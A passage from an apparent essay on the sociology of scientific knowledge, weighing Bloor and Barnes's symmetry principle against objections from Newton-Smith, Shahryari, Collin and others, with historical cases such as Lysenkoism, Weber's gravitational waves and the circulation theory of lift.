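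Freedman's example of a bird shows another limit. She looks out of her window one morning, sees a bird on the sill and believes that there is one. The next day she asks herself whether she was properly awake and whether the light was good, and concludes that there was a bird. Her commitment to norms about reliable observation helps to explain her second, considered belief, but her first belief needed only eyesight. She concludes that beliefs can differ in their types of cause. That seems correct, and it counts against sameness of type taken literally. However, both beliefs are rational. They differ in that only the second is reflective, and a person can reflect carefully on a belief and still get it wrong, as Priestley did.

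### Why credibility and not truth

In "Relativism, Rationalism and the Sociology of Knowledge" (1982), Barnes and Bloor restate the symmetry principle as the equivalence postulate, which holds that all beliefs are on a par in the causes of their credibility. Whether a belief is true or false, they argue, the investigator must explain why people find it credible by looking for the particular local causes. They add that this does not make all beliefs equally true or equally false.

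Barnes and Bloor have a good reason for writing "credibility" here. A theory's truth usually can't explain a change of opinion about it, because the truth stays the same while opinion changes. Young's wave theory of light was no truer in 1820 than in 1803, but it was much more credible. One cause of the change was that Augustin Fresnel had worked out a mathematical version of the theory, which implied that there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc, and François Arago had looked for the spot and found it. An Edinburgh sociologist can cite the spot, the mathematics and the surprise of Fresnel's opponents in his explanation without also having to say that the wave theory is true.

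Bloor can accept most of the objection that the spot was there *because* light behaves as a wave, so the theory's truth helps explain its success. He agrees that the world, including the behaviour of light, acts on scientists. But light had behaved in the same way for everyone who thought it was made of particles. The difference by 1820 was in what people had calculated and where they had looked.

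Barnes and Bloor also say that an investigator should ask of every belief whether people hand it down as part of their routine skills, whether the authorities tell people to hold it, whether established institutions teach it, whether it serves anybody's interests, and whether it helps people pursue their shared goals. For the multiplication table, the answer to most of these questions is yes. Those answers don't discredit the table, but they help explain why nearly everybody believes it, including the many people who could not prove any of it.

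If the equivalence postulate only requires us to ask the same questions about every belief, it is close to methodological symmetry and just as hard to object to. More controversially, Barnes and Bloor also say in the 1982 paper that they see no sense in the idea that some standards are "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted as such", and they infer that rational and irrational beliefs do not belong to two natural kinds. Freedman accepts their relativism about standards but argues that symmetry does not follow from it. Norms of reasoning may have the same social origins as table manners and still affect what people believe in a way that nothing else does, just as table manners affect how people eat. This seems right. A cause's origin and its effects are separate questions, so a theory about the origin of norms cannot show that beliefs formed by following them have the same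 types of cause as beliefs formed by ignoring them.

### What counts as evidence for what

The philosopher Ernan McMullin proposed dividing the influences on scientists into epistemic factors, such as evidence and argument, and social factors. Bloor replied in "The Sociology of Reasons" (1984), whose subtitle gives his thesis that "epistemic factors" are really "social factors". In *A Tension in the Strong Program*, Shahryari (2021) reconstructs how Bloor argued for this over the years.

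Bloor starts from the fact that nothing is evidence by itself. The rising water was evidence that red lead absorbs phlogiston only for someone who assumed that inflammable air is phlogiston. Someone with different assumptions would take it as evidence for something else, or ignore it. Any body of evidence is consistent with several theories, so scientists need something more to choose between them, and philosophers usually suggest criteria such as simplicity. But scientists and philosophers disagree about what makes one theory simpler than another and how much simplicity matters, and Bloor asks why a community settled on one answer. He thinks only the agreement of its experts can ultimately explain this. Similarly, he says that when a result is unexpected, a scientist can nearly always save a theory by adding a suitable assumption, and she relies on the tradition she works in to judge whether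 this is a sensible repair or an evasion.

A dispute about gravitational waves illustrates the argument. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, and by 1975 physicists agreed that Weber had made a mistake. Collins, who interviewed them, argued that the failures alone could not have settled the matter. To know whether a detector works, one has to know whether there are waves to detect, which was what the physicists were arguing about. He found that they also relied on their opinions of one another's honesty, skill and laboratories. Iseda recounts in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* that Allan Franklin re-examined the case and found plenty of scientific reasons for rejecting Weber's claim. Weber had processed his signals differently from most of his critics, but some of them also tried his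 method and still found nothing, and Weber admitted to an error in his data analysis. Collins replied that he had never called the physicists unreasonable. He said that scientific reasons did play a part, but that "reasonableness" is itself a social category.

Collins and Franklin both think that the physicists had reasons and that no mechanical rule told them what to conclude. Bloor's argument makes it very plausible that people need socially maintained assumptions before they can treat anything as evidence. But it doesn't establish the claim in his subtitle, because a thing can depend on social arrangements without consisting of them. Without an agreed scale, "20 degrees" would mean nothing, but a thermometer reading also depends on the weather. Similarly, the physicists' agreement on what would count as a fair repetition of Weber's experiment did not determine what their detectors recorded.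 Bloor would answer that applying an agreed standard to a new case always takes further agreement, as he and Barnes argue in their treatment of deduction. Even so, people who agree on how to read an instrument still need the instrument to get a reading.

### Mendelism and Lysenkoism

Critics of symmetry often cite beliefs that seem to have nothing in common except that people hold them. In "Anti-Latour" (1999), a reply to the sociologist Bruno Latour, Bloor discusses one such case, belief in Mendelism and belief in Lysenko's theory. Mendelism is the theory that organisms inherit their characteristics through discrete units, now called genes. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genes and claimed that plants could pass on changes they had acquired from their surroundings. With Stalin's support, he had Mendelian genetics banned from Soviet teaching and research in 1948. By then Nikolai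 Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had died in prison. It seems natural to say that people came to believe in genes because of the evidence and in Lysenko's theory because of the secret police.

Bloor replies that the same kinds of cause operated on both sides. Real plants affected the Mendelians and the Lysenkoists alike, through their senses and their practical work. Both groups interpreted what they saw using inherited ideas. Both also relied on institutions, authority and the support of people whose interests their theory served. As Shahryari notes, Bloor insists that symmetry requires the same kinds of cause on each side, not the same particular causes.

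The history supports him on several points. Lysenko's followers were not all frightened or dishonest. Many were practical farmers and breeders who had a home-grown tradition of plant breeding to draw on and could see that the way seeds are treated affects how they grow. The Mendelians had interests too. In a study of the dispute about heredity in Edwardian Britain, Donald MacKenzie and Barnes connected the views of both the Mendelians and their opponents, the biometricians, with wider social and political outlooks. Most people who believe in genes today have never bred a pea plant and accept what they learn from teachers and textbooks, as a Soviet student did in 1950.

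Apart from the truth of one theory, an obvious remaining difference between the two cases is that experiments could influence the authority behind Mendelism, while Lysenko's authority was largely protected from them. In the West, a geneticist with awkward results could publish them, and other geneticists might change their minds. After 1948, a Soviet biologist with results that favoured genes had good reason to keep quiet. This difference is causal, and an investigator can describe it without saying which theory of heredity she accepts. Whether it is a difference in *type* depends on how finely she sorts causes, since "authority" covers both cases but "authority that gives way to contrary results" covers only one. Bloor's list of common causes is therefore accurate, but its headings are so broad that it would be accurate in almost any case. The comparison gives much better support to methodological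 symmetry, because we found the difference by asking about authority on both sides.

### Bridges that stand and bridges that fall

Defenders of the strong programme use an analogy to make it seem less strange that the same types of cause should explain all beliefs. Engineers use the same mechanics to explain why some bridges stand and others fall. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940 and twisted apart in a moderate wind four months later. Its replacement has a much stiffer deck and is still standing. The wind and the weight and stiffness of the deck explain both outcomes, and nobody would instead explain the replacement's survival by saying that it is a good bridge.

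In practice, though, engineers explain the two differently. They look for a particular fault when a bridge falls, such as a cracked joint or a deck that was too flexible, but can usually explain why a bridge stands by saying that its designers and builders did their work properly.

But this difference mostly reflects what people find surprising. Engineers investigate bridges that fall down because they expect bridges to stand. If most bridges fell down, they would investigate the ones that stayed up. A full explanation of why the second Tacoma bridge stands might start with its designers having done their work properly, but the rest would be about stiffness and wind.

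The analogy does help the critics of symmetry in one way. Stiffness appears in both explanations, and it is a large part of what makes a bridge good. The first bridge had too little of it, and the second has enough. In the same way, the quality of people's reasoning could appear in the explanation of every belief, high in some cases and low in others. The types of cause would then be the same on both sides, as Bloor requires, but the quality of reasoning would be one of them, as his critics have always said. The analogy shows that symmetry does not require treating good and bad reasoning as equally good, but it leaves open whether the quality of reasoning affects belief as stiffness affects bridges.

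### Does the programme need laws?

The philosopher Finn Collin argued in 2011 that the strong programme fails by its own standard of explanation. Barnes and Bloor never say exactly what they take a causal explanation to be. Collin thinks they implicitly rely on something close to Carl Hempel's model, in which one explains an event by deducing it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. To explain the content of a scientific theory this way, a sociologist would need laws linking social conditions to the theories people accept, and it is hard to believe that any exist. The sociologist could adopt a looser notion of explanation, but that would also admit the sort of explanation philosophers give, such as that Lavoisier believed in oxygen because his weighings supported it. According to Collin, the programme would then have given up its aim of replacing the philosophy of science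 with a branch of natural science.

Collin's interpretation has some basis in what Bloor wrote. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, Bloor says that sociologists should look for regularities and build theories to explain them. Shahryari also reports that Bloor privately told Martin Kusch, another contributor to the sociology of scientific knowledge, that he accepted that every kind of argument or reason is identical with some kind of social entity, and that there are laws of the form "arguments of type A are acceptable in social structures of type S".

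But the programme does not need such laws, and its own principles give grounds to doubt that they exist. Under the tenet of causality, other causes work alongside social ones. If Priestley's conclusion depended partly on what happened to some red lead, nobody could derive it from a law and facts about eighteenth-century society alone. Davidson also argued, with his example of the rock and the window, that we can know one thing caused another without having a law. Drawing on Davidson's anomalous monism, Kusch suggests a compatible interpretation of Bloor's work, in which each particular reason, in its historical setting, is a particular social institution, but no strict laws connect the rational and the social in general.

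Sociologists can support causal claims without laws by comparing cases. Bloor does this in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011), his history of early theories of how wings produce lift. German engineers adopted the circulation theory, which traces lift to a circulating flow of air around the wing, while leading British experts resisted it for years. The two groups knew much of the same mathematics and were studying the same phenomenon. But the Germans came from a tradition of technical mechanics and the British from the mathematical physics taught at Cambridge, and Bloor argues that these traditions led them to judge the theory differently. The comparison cannot prove this, because Britain and Germany differed in many other ways, but it is the kind of evidence historians usually have to rely on.

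Collin is right that a looser notion of explanation readmits the philosophers' reasons, but Barnes and Bloor had never excluded them. Lavoisier's weighings can be among the causes of his belief, and the sociologist will go on to ask why weights mattered so much to him. Methodological symmetry rules out choosing this explanation because one agrees with Lavoisier. The programme therefore keeps the symmetry rule, but sociologists can no longer expect their explanations to replace the philosophers' explanations everywhere.

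Collin also thinks that sociologists of science claim too much for the case studies they are proudest of. The sociologist Stephen Cole made a similar complaint, which Iseda discusses. Cole accepted that social processes influence what scientists do from day to day, but he denied that anyone had shown how these processes lead to the specific content of a scientific idea, such as *E* = *mc*². Sociologists can answer this complaint only with better case studies, not with an argument about the nature of explanation.

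### If reasons are social, what was the complaint?

Shahryari argues that Bloor's thesis about reasons undermines his complaint about asymmetry. Bloor complains that Lakatos, Laudan and others use two types of cause, since they explain rational beliefs by reasons and irrational beliefs by social causes. But Bloor also says that rational causes are "really nothing more than a species of social causes". If that is true, Lakatos used only one type of cause, and his explanations were symmetrical. Bloor also seems to contradict himself, because calling Lakatos's explanations asymmetrical implies that reasons and social causes differ in type, which he denies when he writes about reasons.

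Bloor can escape the contradiction. A medieval doctor might think that head injuries cause some seizures and demons cause the others. We can complain that he uses two types of cause, even though we think that all seizures come from the brain, because we are describing his theory without accepting its distinctions. In the same way, Bloor can say that Lakatos explains beliefs by what *Lakatos* takes to be two types of cause, without implying that there are two. Shahryari insists, correctly, that the premises of the argument are Bloor's own statements, but Bloor can be speaking there about how his opponents classify causes.

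Shahryari's further objection is harder to answer. Suppose a follower of Lakatos reads Bloor, agrees that reasons are social, and changes nothing else. She still says that the Germans accepted the circulation theory because they had good reasons, and that the British resisted it because of economic pressure or bad philosophy. Since all of these causes now count as social, Bloor can no longer object that she uses two types of cause.

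Bloor can object that the follower of Lakatos stops too soon on one side. Freedman thinks that Bloor contrasts reasons that come from human interaction with reasons whose authority supposedly comes from beyond it, and that he never meant to contrast social factors with reasons. In the first chapter of his book, he attacks people who believe in the second kind of reason for treating logic and rationality as needing no explanation. Shahryari offers Bloor a similar defence by treating explanation by reasons and explanation by social causes as two levels. The follower of Lakatos gives the deeper, social explanation for the British but not for the Germans. Bloor can fairly ask this follower why German engineers found the circulation theory convincing, and what in their training made its assumptions seem acceptable.

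But if she answers those questions, he has no complaint left, even if she still thinks that the Germans reasoned better. The word "social" is then too broad to separate Bloor from his opponents. Iseda observes that sociologists of science use it in two senses. It can mean influences from outside scientific reasoning, such as political interests, or anything scientists do together, including checking one another's results. In the broad sense, science can be both entirely social and entirely rational. So Iseda would like sociologists to try to explain why scientific communities are unusually good at producing and controlling new phenomena, such as aeroplanes that fly. They would do the same for a country with an unusually low crime rate, and wouldn't argue that there was nothing special about it.

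Shahryari's preferred solution is for Bloor to say that social factors are only part of a reason. Reasons would then differ in type from purely social causes, Bloor's original complaint would make sense again, and every belief would still have social causes. Shahryari adds that Bloor would have to say what the other part is. Barnes had already given a plausible answer in 1976. If people everywhere share some basic dispositions to reason, then part of what makes a consideration convincing comes from human nature rather than from any particular community. Bloor would have to withdraw the claim that epistemic factors are only social factors, but that claim never fitted well with natural rationality.

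## Newton-Smith's case that following reason needs its own kind of explanation

If people everywhere share some basic dispositions to reason, an investigator could explain many beliefs by saying that the believers used those dispositions. Newton-Smith argues in the tenth chapter of *The Rationality of Science* that this is often the right explanation, and that it differs in kind from the one we need when people defy reason. He thinks that Barnes and Bloor are wrong about symmetry, but also that Lakatos and Laudan, whom Barnes and Bloor opposed, misunderstood what it takes to explain a belief.

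Newton-Smith compares Lakatos and Laudan's view to Newtonian mechanics, in which a body moving at a steady speed in a straight line needs no explanation, and only a change of speed or direction calls for a force. Similarly, Laudan wrote that when a thinker does what is rational, "we need inquire no further into the causes". On this view, as Newton-Smith puts it, "sociology is only for deviants". Laudan left sociologists such problems as why a scientist accepts the worse of two theories, or gives an anomaly more weight than it deserves. Lakatos hoped to leave them even less, because he expected a better theory of rationality to show that many apparent lapses had been reasonable decisions.

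### Explaining without agreeing

Newton-Smith starts with actions. A keen and successful philosophy student gives up the subject for Chinese, and his teachers wonder whether their department is failing. He wants an academic career more than he wants to study what he most enjoys. He believes that there will be no jobs in philosophy but that he has a reasonable chance of one in Chinese studies, and he is confident that he can reach the required standard. His goal and beliefs explain the switch, and they would explain it just as well if an academic career were a foolish ambition and universities were about to close their Chinese departments. Newton-Smith calls this a minimal rational account, or minirat account. It shows that the agent did what he thought would best achieve his goal, and the explainer passes no judgement on the goal or the beliefs.

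Newton-Smith thinks that almost everything people do, including the decisions scientists make, has a minirat account. The exceptions are actions that go against the agent's own best judgement, which he suggests leaving to psychoanalysts. For example, physicists once used one formula for the radiation a black body gives off at low temperatures and another for high temperatures. In 1900 Max Planck found a single formula that worked at any temperature, and physicists adopted it partly because they valued unified theories. A historian who thinks unity is overrated can give this explanation equally well, since it depends only on what the physicists valued.

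This is why Newton-Smith objects to Lakatos's use of modern standards to explain past decisions. He proposes that historians instead use a separate model for each period, describing what scientists then thought made a theory good. A decision that looks unscientific today may fit the model for its own time very well, and in that case Newton-Smith sees no need for a sociologist to explain it.

A minirat account can also cite goals that have nothing to do with science. Newton-Smith imagines a scientist who works on the theory the church prefers because he hopes for high office in the church. He also imagines a young scientist who wants tenure and joins the head of department's research programme, though he privately thinks it inferior. We can ask what gave these people their ambitions, but we can ask the same about a scientist who only wants to find the best theory, because not every society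 has institutions that make people want that. So Newton-Smith agrees with Barnes and Bloor that investigators should look for the social and economic causes of people's goals in every case. For actions, he thinks symmetry fails only because of the few people who act against their own judgement.

### Two people and one chair

Newton-Smith disagrees with Barnes and Bloor much more about beliefs. His argument about perception concerns two people, Isabel and Icabod. Isabel's senses are working normally, and she is sitting on a chair and believes that she is. Icabod is on the floor but sincerely believes that he is on a chair. He talks about it and tries to swing his legs. We explain Isabel's belief by saying that there is a chair, which causes the sights and sensations that lead her to believe in it. We can't explain Icabod's belief this way, so we look for another cause, such as a hallucinogen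 or a history of psychiatric illness.

Newton-Smith accepts that both explanations are causal, but he thinks they differ in whether the belief's causes include the state of affairs that makes it true or false. The chair makes Isabel's belief true and causes it, while the absence of a chair makes Icabod's belief false but does not cause it. He concludes that, for simple beliefs like these, we cannot begin to choose a kind of explanation until we know whether the belief is true.

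A defender of symmetry can reply that one theory of perception covers both people, since it describes how eyes, skin and brain normally produce beliefs about furniture and how a hallucinogen affects that process. Similarly, an electrician can use one theory to explain both a smoke alarm set off by a fire and one set off by steam from a shower. Newton-Smith could answer that the theory covers both cases only by describing two different causal routes, and that this difference is enough for his argument. Both sides have a point, because the dispute is again about how finely to sort causes into types.

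The reply works better against Newton-Smith's conclusion about truth. Suppose Isabel has also taken the hallucinogen, and would think she was on a chair wherever she sat. She happens to be on one, so her belief is true, but it has the same kind of cause as Icabod's. Now suppose Icabod is sober and at the theatre, where he mistakes a chair painted on a flat board for a real one. His belief is false, but nothing has interfered with his eyes or brain, and he formed it the way people normally form true beliefs about chairs. So knowing whether a belief is true doesn't tell us what kind of explanation it needs.

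*Saving symmetry principle IV* (2014), a blog post about the history of science, interprets symmetry as a ban on this inference from a belief's truth or falsity to the kind of reason behind it. It adds that the banned inference may still lead to true conclusions. For example, most true beliefs about chairs do come from chairs, but an investigator has to find this out in each case.

To find it out, she has to check what Isabel is sitting on, and she will then know that Isabel's belief is true. So Newton-Smith is right that someone who explains perceptual beliefs can hardly avoid learning which of them are true. Methodological symmetry, Bloor's rule that investigators may not let their own opinion of a belief decide how they explain it, allows this as long as she also checks what Icabod is sitting on. Bloor would also not object to her mentioning the chair. In *T. S. Kuhn and the Sociology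 of Science*, he calls the idea that sociological explanations deny the role of the material world a false stereotype.

Newton-Smith does not rest his case on simple beliefs, such as those about chairs. He suspects that Barnes and Bloor might concede the point for these beliefs, and he admits that the argument does not extend to theories. No single object that a scientist can look at makes a general theory true, and a historian may not know whether the theory is true.

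### The dictates of reason

Newton-Smith has a separate argument about theories. He says that a person follows "the dictates of reason" when the reason he would give for a belief really supports it, given his experiences and other beliefs. We explain such a person's belief by showing how his reasons support it. When someone does not follow the dictates of reason, Newton-Smith thinks we need a different type of explanation.

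The man who believed in seven planets because there are seven virtues also believed in a God-given harmony between humanity and the heavens, and his reason supports his belief only in that context. What counts as a reason therefore depends on context, but Newton-Smith denies that it is subjective. A neighbour might share all the man's beliefs about God, harmony and the virtues, but conclude that there are nine planets. Those beliefs wouldn't support his conclusion, however sure of it he felt. Newton-Smith thinks that once we have described the context fully, it is no longer up to the believer whether his reason is a reason.

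People who disagree can therefore receive the same kind of explanation. Ben remembers predictions of catastrophe that came to nothing, and perhaps Anna has never heard of any. If so, she may have had better reason to accept the essay's conclusion, and he to reject it. Minirat accounts would explain them both, whichever of them is right about AI. A historian can obey the symmetry principle and still write mainly about evidence. *Saving symmetry principle IIIa* (2013), an earlier post on the same blog, makes this point against historians who think the principle favours social and political explanations, and treats those explanations as on a par with evidence and argument.

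Newton-Smith thinks minirat accounts fail when a person is rationalising. A slave owner defends slavery by saying that black people are less intelligent than white people. He offers some evidence, but it is much weaker than he would demand for a similar claim about two breeds of horse. His claim also conflicts with his religious belief that God created all men equal in potential. With enough details of this kind, it becomes plausible that he holds the belief partly because it serves his interest as an owner of cheap labour. He would no doubt reject this explanation, but his interest explains his belief better than the reasons he gives, which do not explain it at all. This is Newton-Smith's main counterexample to symmetry.

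Newton-Smith's definition, though, is too broad. It depends on what reason a person *would give* and whether that reason is good, and Miss Not, the prejudiced juror, passes this test because she would cite the testimony. The definition therefore invites a mistake much like Lakatos's, since a belief can have merits in the believer's context that do not explain why she holds it. Newton-Smith could easily repair it with a condition from the first chapter of the book, where he says that a scientific community must see that a theory is better *and* change its mind because of this. An investigator would then have to look for the operative reason in every case, rather than stopping once she had found a good one.

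The slave owner is also a convenient example for Newton-Smith because he is so far from someone who reasons well. Many people reason sincerely but badly. Newton-Smith lists carelessness, lack of intelligence and lack of interest among the ways of failing to follow reason, but says little about them. A gambler, for example, sees a roulette wheel come up black six times in a row and concludes that red is due. He thinks the wheel is fair, so the six blacks don't support his conclusion. But they are why he believes it, and he has no hidden interest in believing it. We explain his belief by describing his reasoning, and we may add that he doesn't understand chance.

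If the gambler puts his money on red, Newton-Smith can explain the *bet* with an ordinary minirat account, which requires only that the gambler thought it the best way to win. To explain the gambler's belief this way, Newton-Smith requires that his reason actually support it, not just that he think it does. Without this extra requirement, minirat accounts would cover the gambler as well as Anna, Ben and the man with his seven planets, but not people like the slave owner. Symmetry would then hold for beliefs about as nearly as Newton-Smith says it does for actions.

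So the extra demand produces much of the asymmetry. Newton-Smith makes it so that the believer's own opinion does not settle what counts as a reason. That is sensible for judging whether the gambler is reasonable, but it is much less clear that it helps explain why he thinks red is due. To show that it does, Newton-Smith would have to argue that real support helps produce belief, the point that Freedman and Nola later took up against the strong programme.

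### An interest in being reasonable

Newton-Smith tries to explain why we usually stop asking questions once we find that somebody believes something for good reasons. He agrees with sociologists that reasonable beliefs are not self-explanatory. He argues that everyone has a standing interest in following reason, because people who never adjusted their beliefs to their experience would not survive for long. We take this interest for granted, so we don't mention it. When somebody goes against reason, we want to know which other interest was stronger, such as the slave owner's interest in cheap labour.

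This seems to concede to Bloor most of what Newton-Smith had denied him. Interests now help to explain both reasonable and unreasonable beliefs, and Newton-Smith himself says that they play a role in forming all beliefs. In Newton-Smith's comparison with mechanics, Laudan treats a reasonable believer as a body on which no force acts. On Newton-Smith's own view, one steady force moves the reasonable believer and a second force has pushed the slave owner off course, but physicists would use the same mechanics to explain both.

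The remaining difference may seem to be only in what we mention. Newton-Smith points out that an insurance inspector will blame a fire on a short circuit without mentioning oxygen, because everybody knows that fires need it. Oxygen is still a cause of the fire. By the same reasoning, the standing interest in following reason is still a cause of a reasonable belief, even if it is too obvious to mention.

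But the two interests affect belief differently. The slave owner's interest favours one particular conclusion, and would still favour it if the evidence turned against it. An interest in following reason favours no conclusion until there is something to reason from. Before the man with the seven planets had thought about virtues and harmony, his interest in being reasonable gave him no preference for seven planets over nine, so to explain why he settled on seven, we have to say what he reasoned from. This difference remains even if we call both causes interests, so the standing interest does not completely restore symmetry.

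The contrast between the two kinds of interest doesn't give Newton-Smith the asymmetry he wants either. The gambler also has an interest in getting things right, since his money depends on it, and he lets what he has seen decide what he believes. His mistake is in how he interprets it. The contrast therefore separates people who are trying to follow the evidence from people who are not, but it doesn't separate good reasoning from bad.

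The interest in survival may also explain less than Newton-Smith suggests. It gives people a reason to form sensible beliefs about food and predators, but being wrong about the number of planets doesn't endanger anyone. Newton-Smith could reply that people can't easily switch off habits that keep them alive, and so reason about planets much as they reason about predators. That is plausible, but then the immediate cause of an astronomer's belief is a habit of reasoning, and survival explains how human beings came to have the habit. Newton-Smith moves in this direction in his last chapter, where he describes following reason as a successful strategy in evolution. This habit seems much like the natural rationality that Barnes had already included among the causes of belief.

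### Judging another person's reasoning

Newton-Smith's investigator has to judge how well other people's reasons support their beliefs, and it is not obvious that Bloor's rules allow this. She can claim to obey the methodological version of those rules, because she assesses only how a belief fits with the believer's other beliefs, not whether she accepts it herself. She may give a minirat account of someone's belief that there are seven planets, though she thinks there are eight. She may also look for a hidden interest behind a belief that she shares. Newton-Smith complains that Bloor failed to see that we can ignore whether we agree with people and still consider whether they reasoned well.

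Bloor's original tenet is harder to satisfy because it applies to rational and irrational beliefs as well as to true and false ones, and Newton-Smith's investigator uses her verdict on someone's rationality to choose a type of explanation. Barnes and Bloor will ask what standard she is using. If she only reports that the man's neighbours would have accepted his argument about planets, she is describing a local norm, and they will be satisfied. But Newton-Smith wants her to say whether the argument *really* supported the belief in that context, which can be very difficult.

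A real case resembles Newton-Smith's imaginary one. In 1611 the Florentine astronomer Francesco Sizzi argued that the four moons Galileo had reported around Jupiter could not exist. People then counted such moons as planets, and Sizzi thought there had to be seven planets, partly because there are seven openings in the human head. Like Newton-Smith's man, he believed that the heavens and humanity correspond. To decide whether his beliefs gave him better reason to reject the moons than to accept them, an investigator would have to weigh the idea of a harmonious world against Galileo's observations through a new instrument, the telescope. Sizzi's contemporaries disagreed about how to do that. The investigator also knows that Galileo was right, and she would probably find it hard to keep this from influencing her verdict.

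The investigator can sometimes avoid the problem by using the believer's own standards. She can suspect the slave owner of rationalising if he demands less evidence about people than about horses, without having a view about how much evidence is enough. She can apply the same test to people she agrees with. An abolitionist who believed in equal intelligence may also have accepted weaker evidence than he would have wanted about horses, perhaps because everyone at his church took equal intelligence for granted. This comparison fits methodological symmetry very well, since the investigator tests everybody in the same way, even if the results differ.

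The comparison can identify people who relax their standards when a conclusion suits them, but not people whose standards are consistently poor. The gambler may reason about dice and lottery numbers just as he reasons about roulette. The investigator must then rely on probability theory, and so on a standard of her own, to say that he is wrong about all of them. She can perhaps do without this verdict if she explains his belief only by describing how he reasoned, but not if her explanation includes the claim that he reasoned badly.

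### Progress and maxirat accounts

Newton-Smith thinks that an investigator must also rely on her own standards to explain scientific progress. Modern scientists can predict and control far more than earlier ones could. He takes this as evidence that their theories are closer to the truth, even though he expects every current theory to turn out false in some respect. To explain why physicists gave up Newton's theory for Einstein's, a historian needs only a minirat account. To explain why the change was an *improvement*, she must also say that the physicists' beliefs about how to compare theories were at least partly true. Newton-Smith uses the term "maxirat account" for an explanation in which the investigator endorses the beliefs or goals she cites.

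Newton-Smith also considers how we would explain a science that had steadily got worse. If the scientists had false beliefs about method, the falsity of those beliefs would help to explain the decline. If their methods were sound, we would look for something that stopped the scientists from using them properly, such as a wish to please the church. In both cases we would have to judge whether their methods were sound.

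Newton-Smith is right that some explanations require us to make judgments of our own, but explanations of why people believe things do not. Suppose a baker uses a recipe because her grandmother taught it to her, and the bread rises because the recipe is good. We have to judge the recipe to explain why the bread rose, but its quality may have had nothing to do with why she used it. Newton-Smith accepts this distinction, and says repeatedly that our opinion of past scientists' methods is irrelevant to why they changed their minds.

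Newton-Smith nevertheless goes too far in thinking that progress refutes symmetry. Bloor's tenets do cover success and failure, so the symmetry principle applies to progress as well as to belief. But in his examples, the quality of the methods helps to explain both outcomes. Good methods lead to improvement and bad ones to decline, just as the stiffness of a bridge's deck helps explain why the bridge stands or falls. This explanation is symmetrical, even though the investigator has to say which methods were good.

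The argument is much more effective against a claim Barnes made in 1977. Barnes expected later scientists to abandon our theories as we abandoned earlier ones, and concluded that present theories should "stand symmetrically" with their predecessors. Newton-Smith agrees that present theories will not last, but points out that a series of false theories can still get closer to the truth. An investigator who treats them all as equal can't ask why later theories predict so much better.

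Newton-Smith claims that the partial truth of scientists' beliefs about method is the only possible explanation of progress. In 1980, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested an alternative in which current theories predict well because scientists have dropped the ones that did not, much as current species are well adapted because others died out. Scientists would still need some sound methods, since they have to care about failed predictions and drop theories because of them. But van Fraassen's alternative suggests that they could make progress while being wrong about a great deal of method.

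Iseda also compares science with evolution, but to show what is still missing when we say that scientists were rational. Biologists use fitness to explain long-term trends, but fitness is rather abstract, so they also want to know which concrete traits made an organism fit. Iseda thinks scientific rationality is related to the institutions of science in a similar way. If we say that scientists made progress because they were rational, we still have to discover which norms and ways of making decisions made their communities rational. Newton-Smith also expects a full account of progress to describe the institutions in which people could use good methods.

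### Why Einstein's theory won

Newton-Smith has one more argument, about what social causes can explain. The sociologist Lewis Feuer had connected the special theory of relativity with the revolutionary atmosphere of Zurich at the start of the twentieth century. Newton-Smith is willing to suppose that nobody in 1905 would have listened to radical ideas about space and time without first getting used to radical ideas about politics. That might explain why physicists were ready for a change, but it would not explain why they chose Einstein's theory over those of Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré. To explain that choice, Newton-Smith says, we need to know what principles physicists used to compare theories.

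A sociologist might hope to avoid this by finding more detailed laws that connect precise social conditions with one precise theory. Newton-Smith replies that such conditions would probably occur only once. A single match between a society and a theory could easily be a coincidence, so we would have no good evidence for the law. If we did have such laws, we could invent new physical theories by applying them to descriptions of different societies, a possibility he finds too outlandish to worry about.

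The argument works well against explanations that cite only very general social conditions. Bloor, for example, connected a revolution in mathematical method in the 1840s with the introduction of centralised, bureaucratic criteria for academic appointments in Germany. The new criteria might well have encouraged mathematicians to try new methods, but we would still want to know why they settled on those particular methods.

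Newton-Smith's argument works less well against the strong programme as a whole, because some social causes favour particular theories. In Bloor's later work on aeroplane wings, the training of German engineers helps to explain why they accepted the circulation theory, not just why they were open to new ideas. Newton-Smith's own explanation of Einstein's success is also partly social by Bloor's standards, because it cites principles that the scientific community upheld, many of which physicists had learned from teachers and colleagues. So the argument shows that explanations must include what scientists thought of the rival theories, but Barnes and Bloor can include this too.

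Newton-Smith's account of scientific method also raises a problem for his minirat accounts. He lists features that count in favour of a theory, such as preserving the successes of earlier theories, suggesting new research and fitting in with other successful theories. These features can conflict, and there is no rule for weighing them. Scientists then have to use their judgement, which Newton-Smith compares to the skill of a wine blender who can't say how he chooses his proportions. Two reasonable scientists may know the same evidence, agree that it supports two theories equally and still prefer different ones.

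In a tie like that, a minirat account can't explain either scientist's preference, because neither had better reasons for his own choice than for the alternative. The choice between Lorentz's theory and Einstein's in 1905 was at least close to such a tie. The two theories made the same predictions about the experiments then in dispute, but only Lorentz's kept the ether, the medium supposed to carry light.

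Laudan had left sociologists to explain choices between equally good theories. Newton-Smith would attribute these choices to judgement, which he thinks improves as people become successful scientists. But scientists develop their judgement by working with other scientists, in a particular place and tradition. Lorentz was 52 in 1905 and had spent much of his career on the physics of the ether, while Einstein was 26 and worked in a patent office. To explain why Lorentz still found the ether plausible, we would probably have to look at his career as well as his arguments.

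## Whether a valid argument compels belief by itself

Physicists in 1905 had some room for judgement in choosing between the theories of Lorentz and Einstein, but a valid deductive argument seems to leave none. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, so anyone who accepts the premises appears to have to accept the conclusion, whatever her training or career. Martin Hollis and the sociologist Steven Lukes had argued that people in every culture must share some simple rules of logic, which would make local causes unlikely to explain why people accept those rules. Barnes and Bloor replied in their 1982 paper that even the simplest deduction needs a causal explanation.

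### The Tortoise and the notebook

They relied partly on a comic dialogue from 1895, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles has just caught up with the Tortoise, who tells him about a stranger race-course. Most people think they can finish it in two or three steps, but it has infinitely many, each longer than the one before. It turns out to be a short argument from Euclid, which Achilles writes in his notebook:

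(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise describes two readers who do not yet have to accept Z. One grants that Z follows from A and B, but does not accept A and B. The other accepts A and B, but does not accept that Z must be true if they are. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as the second reader and to force him by logic to accept Z.

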